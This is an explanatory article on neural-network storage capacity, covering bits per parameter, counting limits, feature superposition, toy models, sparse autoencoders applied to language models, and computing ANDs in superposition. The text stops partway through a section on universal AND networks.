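# How Much Information Neural Networks Store: Superposition, Bits per Parameter, and the Comparison with Brains

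## What does it mean for a network to store information?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers in small steps until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. Afterwards, the network can reproduce some of the information in the examples. A language model, which is a network that predicts the next piece of a text, can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although nobody entered that fact in a table. The fact is spread across numbers that also store many other facts.

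Researchers study this kind of storage at two places in a network. Some look at the signals inside it while it processes an input. Networks appear to represent more properties of an input than they have dimensions for, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys it at length. Other researchers look at the parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and estimate how much of the training data they hold once training ends. Neuroscientists ask similar questions about the brain, where the connections between nerve cells take the place of parameters. All of these researchers use the word "capacity", often for quantities that differ by many orders of magnitude.

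### Neurons, layers and transformers

The basic unit of an artificial network is the neuron, a short calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a number called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total (Stanford lecture slides, *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*). A common choice, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

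A neuron's output on a particular input is its activation. A language model's activations change with every word it processes, but in ordinary use its weights don't change after training. Anything the model retains from its training data must therefore be stored in the weights, while the activations hold only what the network is using at the moment. A layer's activations form a list of n numbers, where n is the layer's width, and this list can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and is usually a direction in that space. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present.

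Almost all large language models are transformers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains this architecture from the basics. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in an embedding table, which has one row of n numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The resulting vector passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, each of which adds something to it.

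Every block has two main parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it scores the earlier tokens for relevance and adds a weighted sum of information from their vectors. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", attention lets the vector for "it" take up information from "chicken" and "road". The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a first weight matrix to produce a longer list of neuron activations, applies the nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to n numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular reading of the MLP as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies what the network should add when a pattern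 appears. After the last block, a final matrix converts the vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

Bits per parameter depends on which parameters are counted. The original transformer had a width of 512 and 2,048 neurons in each MLP, so the two MLP matrices of a block held about 2.1 million weights and the attention part about 1.05 million. The embedding table is additional, and in a small model with a large vocabulary it can have more parameters than the rest of the model combined. A figure for bits per parameter therefore means little unless we know whether it includes the table.

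### The information in a fact

Information theory measures the information in a fact by the alternatives it rules out. Identifying one of two equally likely options takes one bit, and identifying one of V takes log2 V bits, because each bit halves the number of options left. When the options are not equally likely, the measure is the entropy, which is the average of log2(1/p) weighted by p, the probability of each option. For example, if a dataset has only two employers and people split evenly between them, a person's employer carries one bit of information. If nine people in ten work for the same employer, it carries about 0.47 bits on average.

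In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used this principle to test language models. They invented people, drew each person's attributes at random, and wrote short English biographies from the results. Because they had chosen the possible values for each attribute, they knew exactly how much information each biography contained.

| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
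| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

The 67,200 possible birth dates are 12 months times 28 days times 200 years. When choices are independent, the numbers of options multiply and the bits add, and the total here is 47.6 bits per person, just under six bytes. The sample biography that Allen-Zhu and Li print is more than 300 characters long, but most of those characters carry no information about the person. The wording comes from 50 sentence templates for each attribute, and a thousand rewordings of one biography still contain the same 47.6 bits. The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but that is always the employer's headquarters, so it adds no information once a model has linked each of the 263 employers to its city. Names do add information. Allen-Zhu and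 Li allowed 160 million possible names, and recording which of them occur takes roughly log2(160 million / N) bits per person for N people, or 7.3 bits when there are a million.

A model can also hold part of a fact. If it gives a person's true university a probability of 1/4, where a blind guess would give 1/300, it has supplied 6.2 of the 8.2 bits needed to identify the university, and 2 are still missing. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines the information a model holds about its data as the entropy of the data minus the entropy that remains for someone who has the model. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, under which a network stores a fact only if the right answer scores higher than every other answer, so the university in the example would count as either fully stored or not stored at all.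 Two research groups can therefore correctly report different amounts for the same network.

Both the biographies and the random strings that Morris and colleagues used are artificial, for two reasons. First, a model that correctly completes "2 to the power of 100 is" may have memorised the answer or learned to multiply. Morris and colleagues distinguish unintended memorisation, which is what a model holds about its particular training examples, from generalisation, which is what it holds about the process that produced them. Random data contain no pattern from which to infer an answer, so every correct answer beyond chance must come from storage. Second, Allen-Zhu and Li point out that an engineer who knew the dataset in advance could build it into the network's design and need no trainable parameters. A limit on storage therefore only makes sense for data drawn at random after the design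 is settled.

### The counting limit

Suppose a network has P parameters, each stored in b bits. Each parameter can then take 2^b values, and the network has 2^(bP) possible settings. For a given design, the setting determines every answer the network gives, so two datasets that disagree about even one answer need different settings. To be able to store any one of M such datasets, the network needs at least M settings, which means that bP must be at least log2 M.

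For example, a network with two one-bit parameters has only four possible settings, while three yes-or-no facts have eight possible combinations of answers. No training method or arrangement of neurons will let the network represent more than four of those combinations.

For N facts with V equally likely answers each, there are V^N possible datasets, and the condition becomes bP ≥ N log2 V. Garcia and colleagues state the limit as a minimum number of parameters for a given number of facts. The facts about a million of the invented people, excluding their names, amount to 47.6 million bits, so a network with 8-bit parameters needs at least 5.95 million parameters to store them. No network can store more than b bits per parameter, and trained language models have been found to store well below that limit, roughly 2 to 4 bits.

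Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove the bound for any rule that takes a string of parameters and an input and returns an output, even one that no computer could carry out. It therefore holds regardless of a network's layers, attention or training. A better design can bring a network closer to b bits per parameter but not past it. The theorem applies to almost all datasets in a family, but not every one. For example, a list in which everybody has the same birthday takes very few bits to reproduce. Allowing errors also lowers the number of bits needed, because the network then only has to distinguish datasets that differ by more than the permitted errors. Adler and Shavit show that the number of datasets it must still distinguish sets the same kind of lower bound.

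The argument limits the total number of bits, and it limits the number of parameters only if b is fixed. A single real number of unlimited precision could encode an encyclopedia in its digits. This is why some theorems appear to break the limit. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that a transformer can memorise N facts with only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit note that, in results of this type, describing all the parameters still takes about N bits. A million facts would then fit in a thousand parameters, but each parameter would need roughly a thousand bits, while working models use 32, 16 or fewer.

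### Three meanings of capacity

Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities called "capacity" in work on superposition alone. For storage, the important distinction is between the number of features a layer can represent, the number of functions of those features it can compute, and the number of bits its weights can hold. These grow at very different rates as a layer gets wider.

The number of features a layer can represent may grow exponentially with its width. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but if a small overlap is tolerable, the number that fit rises exponentially with n. This is consistent with the counting limit because features are options, and bits are the logarithm of the number of options. Ten switches can show 1,024 patterns but hold only ten bits. A layer that can indicate any one of F features conveys log2 F bits at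 a given moment, so if F grows exponentially with n, log2 F grows only in proportion to n. When k features are active together, picking them out takes at least k log2(F/k) bits, and a layer of n activations with L distinguishable values each can carry at most n log2 L bits. A layer can therefore represent a large number of features only if they are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input.

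A network can compute far fewer features than it can represent. Adler and Shavit consider networks that must compute many new features, each present when two particular input features are both present. They prove that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n of these, if each parameter has a fixed number of bits. The result follows from the counting limit, because the weights have to specify which pair of inputs each new feature combines, and a layer that connects n neurons to n others has only n² weights. For a width of 1,000, the formula gives about 100,000 new features, up to a constant factor.

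An n-by-n matrix of b-bit weights has 2^(bn²) possible settings, so it can store at most bn² bits. Doubling the width quadruples this limit.

An experiment by Basareh and colleagues shows how easy it is to mistake one of these quantities for another. They trained single-block transformers on random facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, and searched for the narrowest model that could learn a whole set without error. The required width rose only from about 3 for 45 facts to about 19 for 49,920, and the number of facts memorised grew exponentially with width. But every subject and object had its own row in the embedding table, so the table grew with the number of facts, and for the largest set it made up 99% of all parameters. That set contains about 700,000 bits. To store it without the table, the other 4,617 parameters would have to hold about 150 bits each, several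 times the capacity of a 32-bit number, so most of the information must be in the table. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets.

### Synapses and parameters

Nerve cells pass signals to one another through synapses. The strength of a synapse determines how much one cell's activity affects the next, and that strength can change with experience. A weight has the same two roles in an artificial network, so comparisons of storage usually use the number of synapses, S, and the number of parameters, P, rather than the number of neurons. The similarity exists partly because the artificial neuron began as a simplified model of the biological one. The textbook chapter *From Biological to Artificial Neurons* calls the modern version "a heavily idealized caricature" of the original.

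The simplification leaves out noise. A computer reads the same value from a weight every time, but a signal that reaches a synapse sometimes releases no chemical transmitter, and when it does, the size of the response varies. A synapse also has no number format that gives us b, so its capacity depends on how many strengths remain distinguishable despite the noise. If there are L of them, the synapse can hold at most log2 L bits, and S such synapses can hold at most S log2 L.

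Synapses also change while they are in use, over times from milliseconds to years. A language model's weights are normally fixed by the time it answers questions, whereas a brain learns and recalls with the same synapses at the same time. A new memory can therefore weaken an old one, and a brain may be able to hold much more information at one instant than it can retain over time.

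## How can a layer represent more features than it has dimensions?

When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some of the features' directions must overlap, so measuring one feature also picks up part of the others. This is called superposition when the features' values can still be recovered. The number of features that fit depends mainly on how many are active at once and on the method used to read them.

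The standard model of such a layer is linear. Write f for the list of F feature values, most of which are zero on any one input, and give feature i a direction w_i in the n-dimensional space. The layer's activity h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + ... + f_F w_F

The usual shorthand is h = Wf, where W is a matrix with one column for each direction. A readout is a rule for estimating the feature values from h. The simplest readout for feature i takes the dot product of h and w_i, which measures how far h extends along that direction. If every direction has length 1, the result is

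w_i · h = f_i + the sum of (w_i · w_j) f_j over all other features j

The first term is the feature's value, and the sum is the interference. Each other active feature adds its value times its overlap with w_i. An inactive feature adds nothing, however large its overlap, which is why superposition depends on sparsity.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is independently active (1) with probability p and inactive (0) otherwise. One has the direction +1 and the other −1, so h = f_1 − f_2. The readout uses a ReLU to estimate f_1 as the positive part of h and f_2 as the positive part of −h.

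| f_1, f_2 | Probability | h | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 |

The readout fails only when both features are active, because they cancel, which makes h the same as when neither is active. A common measure of accuracy is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the feature. It is 1 for a perfect readout and 0 for one that always guesses the average. Here the mean squared error is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so R² = 1 − p/(1 − p). R² is 0.89 if each feature is active on one input in ten, and rises to 0.99 if each is active on one in a hundred.

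A linear readout, which can only multiply h by a number and add a constant, does much worse. Its best guess for f_1 is p + h/2. For small p, this guess is off by about 1/2 whenever exactly one feature is active. Its R² is 1/2 for every p. Sparsity doesn't help here because a linear readout cannot discard the negative values that the other feature causes. Researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, a linear rule fitted to predict the feature from a layer's activity. In this example, a probe would have an R² of only 1/2 for a feature that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly.

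The alternative to sharing is to give the whole dimension to f_1 and always estimate f_2 as 0, which gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing gives an expected squared error of p² for each feature, or 2p² in total, which is lower whenever p is below 1/2.

### Three features in a plane

Three unit vectors in a plane can point 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of each pair is −1/2. Suppose each vector represents a feature whose value is never negative, and only the first feature is active, with value t. The layer's activation is then t times the first vector, and its dot products with the three vectors are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers all three feature values exactly for every t.

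If all three features are active with the same value, the three directions add up to zero. The layer's activity is then the same as when no feature is active, so every readout gives the same output in both cases.

If only the first two features are active, both with the value 1, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU readout finds the right features but reports them at half strength. A readout designed for at most two active features could still recover both values exactly. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, and every point in a sector is a positive combination of the two directions at the sector's edges in exactly one way, so the readout could find the sector and then calculate the two values.

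### How much overlap is unavoidable

For F directions of length 1 in n dimensions, with F larger than n, the squared dot products of all pairs add up to at least F(F − n)/n, counting each pair in both orders. The proof uses the F-by-F table of all dot products, WᵀW, where the columns of W are the directions. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to F. At most n eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in n dimensions, so the squares of the eigenvalues add up to at least F²/n. The squares of the table's entries have the same sum, and subtracting the F ones on the diagonal leaves at least F(F − n)/n. For three directions in a plane, the minimum is 1.5. Directions 120 degrees apart reach it, because each of the six ordered pairs contributes 1/4.

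This total implies that at least one pair of directions must have an overlap of at least √((F − n)/(n(F − 1))) in absolute value, a limit known as the Welch bound. For a million features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is about 0.032. Adding more features barely raises it, since it never exceeds 1/√n.

The Welch bound rules out smaller overlaps but doesn't guarantee that an arrangement this good exists. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses random directions to prove that low-overlap arrangements exist. A separate coin toss sets each entry of every direction to +1/√n or −1/√n. The chance that two such directions overlap by more than μ is at most 2e^(−nμ²/2). There are about F²/2 pairs, so if F is below e^(nμ²/4), there is some chance that no pair overlaps by more than μ. An arrangement of F directions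 with no overlap above μ must therefore exist.

With a tolerance of 0.1, the formula guarantees about 270,000 directions at a width of 5,000 and about 72 billion at a width of 10,000, because doubling the width squares the number. But at a width of 1,000 it guarantees only 12, far fewer than the 1,000 that fit at right angles. "Exponentially many" is therefore a fair description only if the layer is wide enough for the overlap allowed.

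Feature capacity measures how features share the available dimensions. For a feature whose direction has length 1, it is 1 divided by the sum of that direction's squared overlaps with every feature direction, including itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and each feature in the 120-degree arrangement has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3. The capacities of all features add up to at most n, a result that Shi and colleagues attribute to Scherlis and colleagues (2022). Capacity depends only on the geometry, so two features that point in opposite directions each have a capacity of 1/2 whether they are active on half of all inputs or on one in a million, even though the accuracy of the readout is very different.

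### Why the width depends on the readout

Interference from several active features adds up, so a readout can fail even when the overlap between each pair is small. If at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, and no overlap exceeds μ, the interference is at most kμ. Setting μ to ε/k therefore keeps the error within ε, and the random construction provides overlaps that small at a width of 4k² ln F/ε². This width grows with the square of k but only with the logarithm of F.

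A cleverer arrangement cannot improve on this by much. Garg and colleagues prove that if one linear map must read every combination of k features to within a fixed error, the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(F/k). The bound holds even if the network reads a feature along a different direction from the one that represents it. For example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" may overlap, and a network can still read both exactly if it reads each along a direction at right angles to the one that represents the other. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear map makes little difference to the limit. A ReLU helped a great deal in the two-feature example, but that result was measured by R², which averages over inputs, while the theorem requires accurate readings on every permitted input.

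Sparse optimisation needs far less width. It finds the list of feature values that produces the observed h and has the smallest sum of absolute values. Mathematicians studying compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, proved in the 2000s that for suitable directions this method recovers every combination of k features exactly at a width of order k log(F/k). But it must solve a new optimisation problem for each input, whereas the next layer of a network can apply a linear map and a ReLU in one step.

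A linear map also needs less width if it only has to work on typical inputs. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that a width of order k log F is enough for the map to succeed with high probability on a given set of active features. Interference from different features varies in sign, so much of it cancels, whereas in the worst case all k contributions have the same sign.

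The table compares these results for a million features. It uses natural logarithms and ignores the constants in front of the formulas.

| Readout | Must succeed on | Order of width | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every combination | k² log F | 1,380 | 5,530 |
| One linear map | A given combination, with high probability | k log F | 138 | 276 |
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination | k log(F/k) | 115 | 216 |

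With the constants included, the random construction needs a width of about 22,000 instead of 1,380 for k = 10 and a permitted error of 0.5. These figures show how the requirements grow, but they are not a sound basis for calculating how many features a particular model holds.

### The toy models of 2022

These bounds describe what is possible. To find out what training actually produces, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Researchers in compressed sensing and neuroscience had studied similar codes for decades, but this report gave superposition its current form in AI research and demonstrated it in trained networks.

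Each network receives a list of F feature values, compresses it to n numbers with a matrix W, and tries to reconstruct the list by applying the transpose of W, a bias and a ReLU. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. Because the experimenters generate the features themselves, they can look up every feature's direction in W after training.

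One experiment had 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU always represented only the five most important features. The ReLU version did the same when features were active on every input. As features became sparser, it began to represent additional ones in opposite pairs, starting with the less important features. At high sparsity, all the represented features shared dimensions. With five features in two dimensions, training produced two features at right angles when the features were dense. It produced two opposite pairs when each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, and a pentagon of all five at 90%.

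Elhage and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between the benefit of representing a feature and the harm from interference. In the linear version of their model, overlaps always do more harm than the additional features are worth. With a ReLU, a negative overlap causes no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets the resulting negative number to zero. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, but it reduces the values of active features too. When features are sparser, several are active together less often, so the remaining errors matter less.

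The switch between strategies can be abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. The trained models represented only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. In the pentagon, making one feature gradually rarer first moved the other four towards it. When it was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the best solution changed to two pairs of opposite features, with the rare feature left out.

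When all features were equally important, their capacities clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction matched a regular shape.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In every row the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, so these shapes leave no capacity unused. Larger networks combined several of these shapes in subspaces at right angles to one another, so features in different shapes don't interfere with each other.

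Training arranged features that tend to occur together differently from independent ones. It put them at right angles when the layer had enough dimensions, and in nearby directions when it didn't. With even fewer dimensions, it merged them into a single direction. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, where their interference does no harm.

Later experiments have found the same effect of sparsity. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used 100 features and 20 dimensions. The network dropped most of the features when they were zero on 70% of inputs or fewer, but represented all 100 when they were zero on 98%. Elimadi also trained networks on inputs altered to cause the largest possible error. These networks represented fewer features, and when 70 of the 100 were made very weak, they dropped exactly those 70. The number of features a layer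 represents therefore depends on the training objective as well as the layer's width and the data.

Later work has corrected several details, most of which Shi and colleagues review. Elhage and colleagues already suspected that the regular shapes were partly peculiar to their model, and Scherlis and colleagues found that a slightly different network puts its shared features into one large block instead. Sparsity matters in that network because sharing helps only if the features' values are more prone to extremes than a normal distribution, as the values of a feature that is usually zero tend to be. Tom McGrath calculated the two-feature case exactly, without a bias, and found an outcome missing from the original diagrams, in which two important features that are often active both point the same way. Prieto and colleagues (2026) showed that when features are correlated, overlaps can improve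 the reconstruction, because one feature is then evidence for another. Training their models produced clusters and circles of features. The k² result shows that making features easy for the next layer to read takes considerably more width than giving each one its own direction, which Elhage and colleagues had assumed was enough.

### Neurons that respond to several features

Superposition became popular partly as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties of the input. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two neurons each represent one feature, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere,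 and rotating back recovers the original values exactly. Superposition is defined by overlap between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change.

Polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that random starting weights in such networks sometimes assigned several features to the same neuron, and training then kept them there. People are also unreliable at judging whether a neuron has a recognisable meaning. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) in which people looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons or randomly chosen directions in the language model BERT. They found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions.

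### Evidence from language models

In a language model, nobody knows the features in advance, so researchers cannot look up their directions as they can in a toy model. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) points out that compressed sensing assumes a known W, which is unrealistic for a language model. Researchers have to estimate the directions and the feature values together, using only a large sample of the layer's activity.

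The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the activity of one layer. It converts each activity vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by one of those numbers. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of many nonzero numbers. The entries in the list are often called features, but "latents" is a better name because it leaves open whether they correspond to features of the language model. Researchers choose the number of latents before training.

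In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity. Many latents had clear meanings. One responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to the same concept in several languages, or to errors in code.

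About 65% of the latents in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use. Anthropic hasn't published the model's width, but language models with published designs have widths of thousands or tens of thousands of dimensions. These results are what we would expect if the layer represented far more features than it has dimensions, with only a few active at a time.

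Intervening on a latent gives stronger evidence that it matters to the model. When Templeton and colleagues fixed chosen latents at artificial values, the model's output changed in ways that matched the latents' apparent meanings. But Shi and colleagues note that Templeton's team adjusted the strengths by hand and presented selected successes. Marks and colleagues (2025) measured effects on a specific task, making verbs agree with their subjects, in a model with 70 million parameters. About 100 latents accounted for most of the model's behaviour on the task, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. But the model performed badly when they removed the part of its activity that the autoencoders had failed to rebuild, so the latents did not fully explain its behaviour.

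Models that play board games allow a more direct check, because the true position on the board is known. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) tested whether single autoencoder latents could identify properties of a chess position. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best autoencoders scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 when the chess model had random weights. Linear probes, which were trained on labeled examples of these properties, scored 0.98. The autoencoders therefore captured some of the model's information about the board, but much less than it contained.

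None of these experiments measures how many features a layer represents. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found that some neurons each respond to many unrelated word combinations, and that the sum of three neurons picks out one compound word almost perfectly. Superposition would produce this pattern, but they did not try to show that the recoverable features outnumber the neurons. Superposition in language models is therefore well supported by indirect evidence, but its extent is unknown.

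### Why the number of latents is not the number of features

An autoencoder with more latents can divide one feature into several. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated data with exactly two underlying features. An autoencoder with 1,000 latents achieved a better training score than the best one with two, across a wide range of sparsity penalties. The extra latents improved the score without corresponding to anything in the data. A small autoencoder makes the opposite error and merges features that often occur together.

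A latent can also fail to activate on some inputs that fit its apparent meaning. Chanin and colleagues found one that activated on words beginning with S but not on the word "short". Another latent, specific to "short", encoded the information about its first letter instead. This reduces the number of active latents, which lowers the sparsity penalty. In some autoencoders, problems of this kind affected about a third of the cases tested.

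The random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights, also affects the result, though sometimes only slightly. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two autoencoders of 3,072 latents that differed only in their seeds, and 94% of the latents in one had a similar counterpart in the other. When Braun and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders only to preserve the language model's output, different seeds produced different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that don't reappear carry little of the useful information and, as a group, tend to occupy the same subspace each time. Repeated runs can therefore identify the same important part of the space but find different numbers of directions in it.

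The most serious doubts about autoencoders come from comparing them with partly random ones. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or allowed to move only slightly from them. These scored 0.87 on a test of how well a written description predicts when a latent is active, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts through the latents. High scores on such tests are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own directions. In a separate test with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, two common designs accounted for about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions, although another design recovered nearly all. The criticism doesn't apply to every test. An autoencoder with random directions did markedly worse than trained ones when Makelov and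 colleagues checked whether changing a few latents could control the model's behaviour on a specific task.

Even a perfect method for counting features would need a definition of a feature. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that some language models arrange the months of the year in a circle within a two-dimensional subspace. An autoencoder gives each latent a single direction, so it covers such a circle with several latents. The circle could be one two-dimensional feature, but it could also be twelve correlated features with one direction each, since Prieto and colleagues obtained a similar circle by compressing features of that kind.

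## How many features can a network compute with, and not only represent?

Reading a feature back from a layer recovers what was already there, but a network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "this text is in French and asks a question". When a layer computes more new features than it has neurons by having them share neurons, researchers call this computation in superposition.

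The usual test case is the pairwise AND, a feature that is 1 when two particular input features are both 1, and 0 otherwise. A single ReLU neuron can compute it with a weight of 1 on each input and a bias of −1. The neuron's total is then 1 when both inputs are 1. Otherwise it is 0 or −1, and the ReLU outputs 0. But 1,000 input features form 499,500 pairs, so computing every AND this way would take 499,500 neurons.

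### Why computing costs more than representing

Directions for representing features can be random. The formula for nearly orthogonal directions gives a layer of width 4,096 room for about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions with overlaps of at most 0.2. If no more than two features are active, the interference is at most 0.4, so a readout that checks whether each value exceeds 1/2 always identifies the active features correctly.

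Such a layer can even hold enough information for every AND. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how wide a layer with random directions must be for separate neurons in the next layer to read all the pairwise ANDs from it. For a million features with ten active, their formulas give widths between about 1,400 and 2,600, though the formulas are exact only in the limit of large numbers. The lower figure is for neurons with the best possible bias, when all outputs must be correct with high probability. The higher figure is for a bias halfway between the totals for one and two active inputs, when the expected number of errors must approach zero, which is a stricter requirement because a rare input can cause many errors at once.

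However, the next layer in this calculation has one neuron for each of 500 billion ANDs, so most of the network's size comes from the neurons and weights that do the computing. The weights that compute an AND must specify which two inputs it combines, whereas random directions can represent features without recording how they relate.

### The limit from counting tasks

Adler and Shavit turn this requirement into a lower bound. Suppose one network design must be able to compute any ordered list of F different ANDs, with its parameters determining which list it computes. The order matters because later layers take each AND from a particular position. By the counting limit, each list needs its own parameter setting. For example, four input features form six pairs, which give 6 × 5 = 30 ordered lists of two different ANDs. The parameters therefore need at least log2 30, or about 4.9 bits.

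For larger lists, counting the possible orders is enough. F different ANDs can appear in F! orders, where F! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to F. Since log2 F! is roughly F log2 F − 1.44F, the parameters must hold on the order of F log F bits. A network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight has only on the order of n² bits, so F can be at most on the order of n²/log n, the limit mentioned earlier.

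For n = 4,096, n²/log2 n is about 1.4 million. This leaves out constants, which can matter a lot. Two layers of 16-bit weights at this width hold 537 million bits, and setting log2 F! equal to that number gives a limit of about 23 million ANDs. Both figures are far smaller than the 6 × 10¹⁷ features that the same width can represent.

Adler and Shavit prove that the limit grows at the same rate even if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is below one half. Shi and colleagues add that the share must be measured over inputs that activate one of the requested pairs. Otherwise, a network that always outputs zero could meet the requirement when F is much smaller than the number of possible pairs, because it would be right on most inputs with two active features.

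The bound is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter, because the parameters then only have to specify which pairs are on the list. If the list contains every pair, only one set is possible, so specifying it takes no bits.

### A construction close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that exactly computes any list of F ANDs using on the order of √F log F neurons. The lower bound is on the order of √(F log F). Again ignoring constants, these formulas give about 20,000 and 4,500 neurons for a million ANDs.

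The network assigns a random set of neurons to each AND. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) gives a small example in which neurons 4 and 10 together compute "x3 and x6". Each input connects to both neurons with a weight of 1, and each neuron has a bias of −1, so both neurons output 1 when both inputs are active.

In a larger network, the sets overlap, and some neurons in a set also respond to other pairs. Averaging over the whole set makes their effect small. The network then writes the averages into a new random code and sets small values to zero, which removes the remaining error. Because the result is exact, errors don't build up over many such layers.

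The inputs are also in superposition, and separating them would produce a list with one entry per feature, far longer than n. But separating the inputs and sending them to their sets of neurons are both linear steps, so Adler and Shavit multiply the two matrices in advance. The network contains only the resulting n-by-n matrix and never produces the long list.

An input that appears in very many ANDs would activate too many neurons under this scheme. When there are a million ANDs, each input that appears in more than about 32 of them instead gets its own reusable set of neurons. ANDs that combine a frequent input with a rare one need a third method.

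This construction assumes that at most two inputs are active. For k active inputs, the number of neurons grows by a factor of order k2^k log m, where m is the number of input features. For k = 10, k2^k is 10,240. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet averaged up to 300 active latents per token, so the construction doesn't explain how a language model could compute with that many features at once.

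### Computing every pair at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that needs far fewer neurons for a different task, called universal AND, which is to compute the AND of every pair of m inputs. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it is active whenever at least two inputs in its subset are. To read the AND of inputs a and b, one averages the neurons that read both.

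Suppose that 100 neurons read both a and b, and three of them also read c. If a and b are active, all 100 neurons output 1, so the readout, which is their average, is also 1. If a and c are active instead, only the three neurons that also read c respond, and the readout is 0.03. Sparsity keeps these accidental responses rare.

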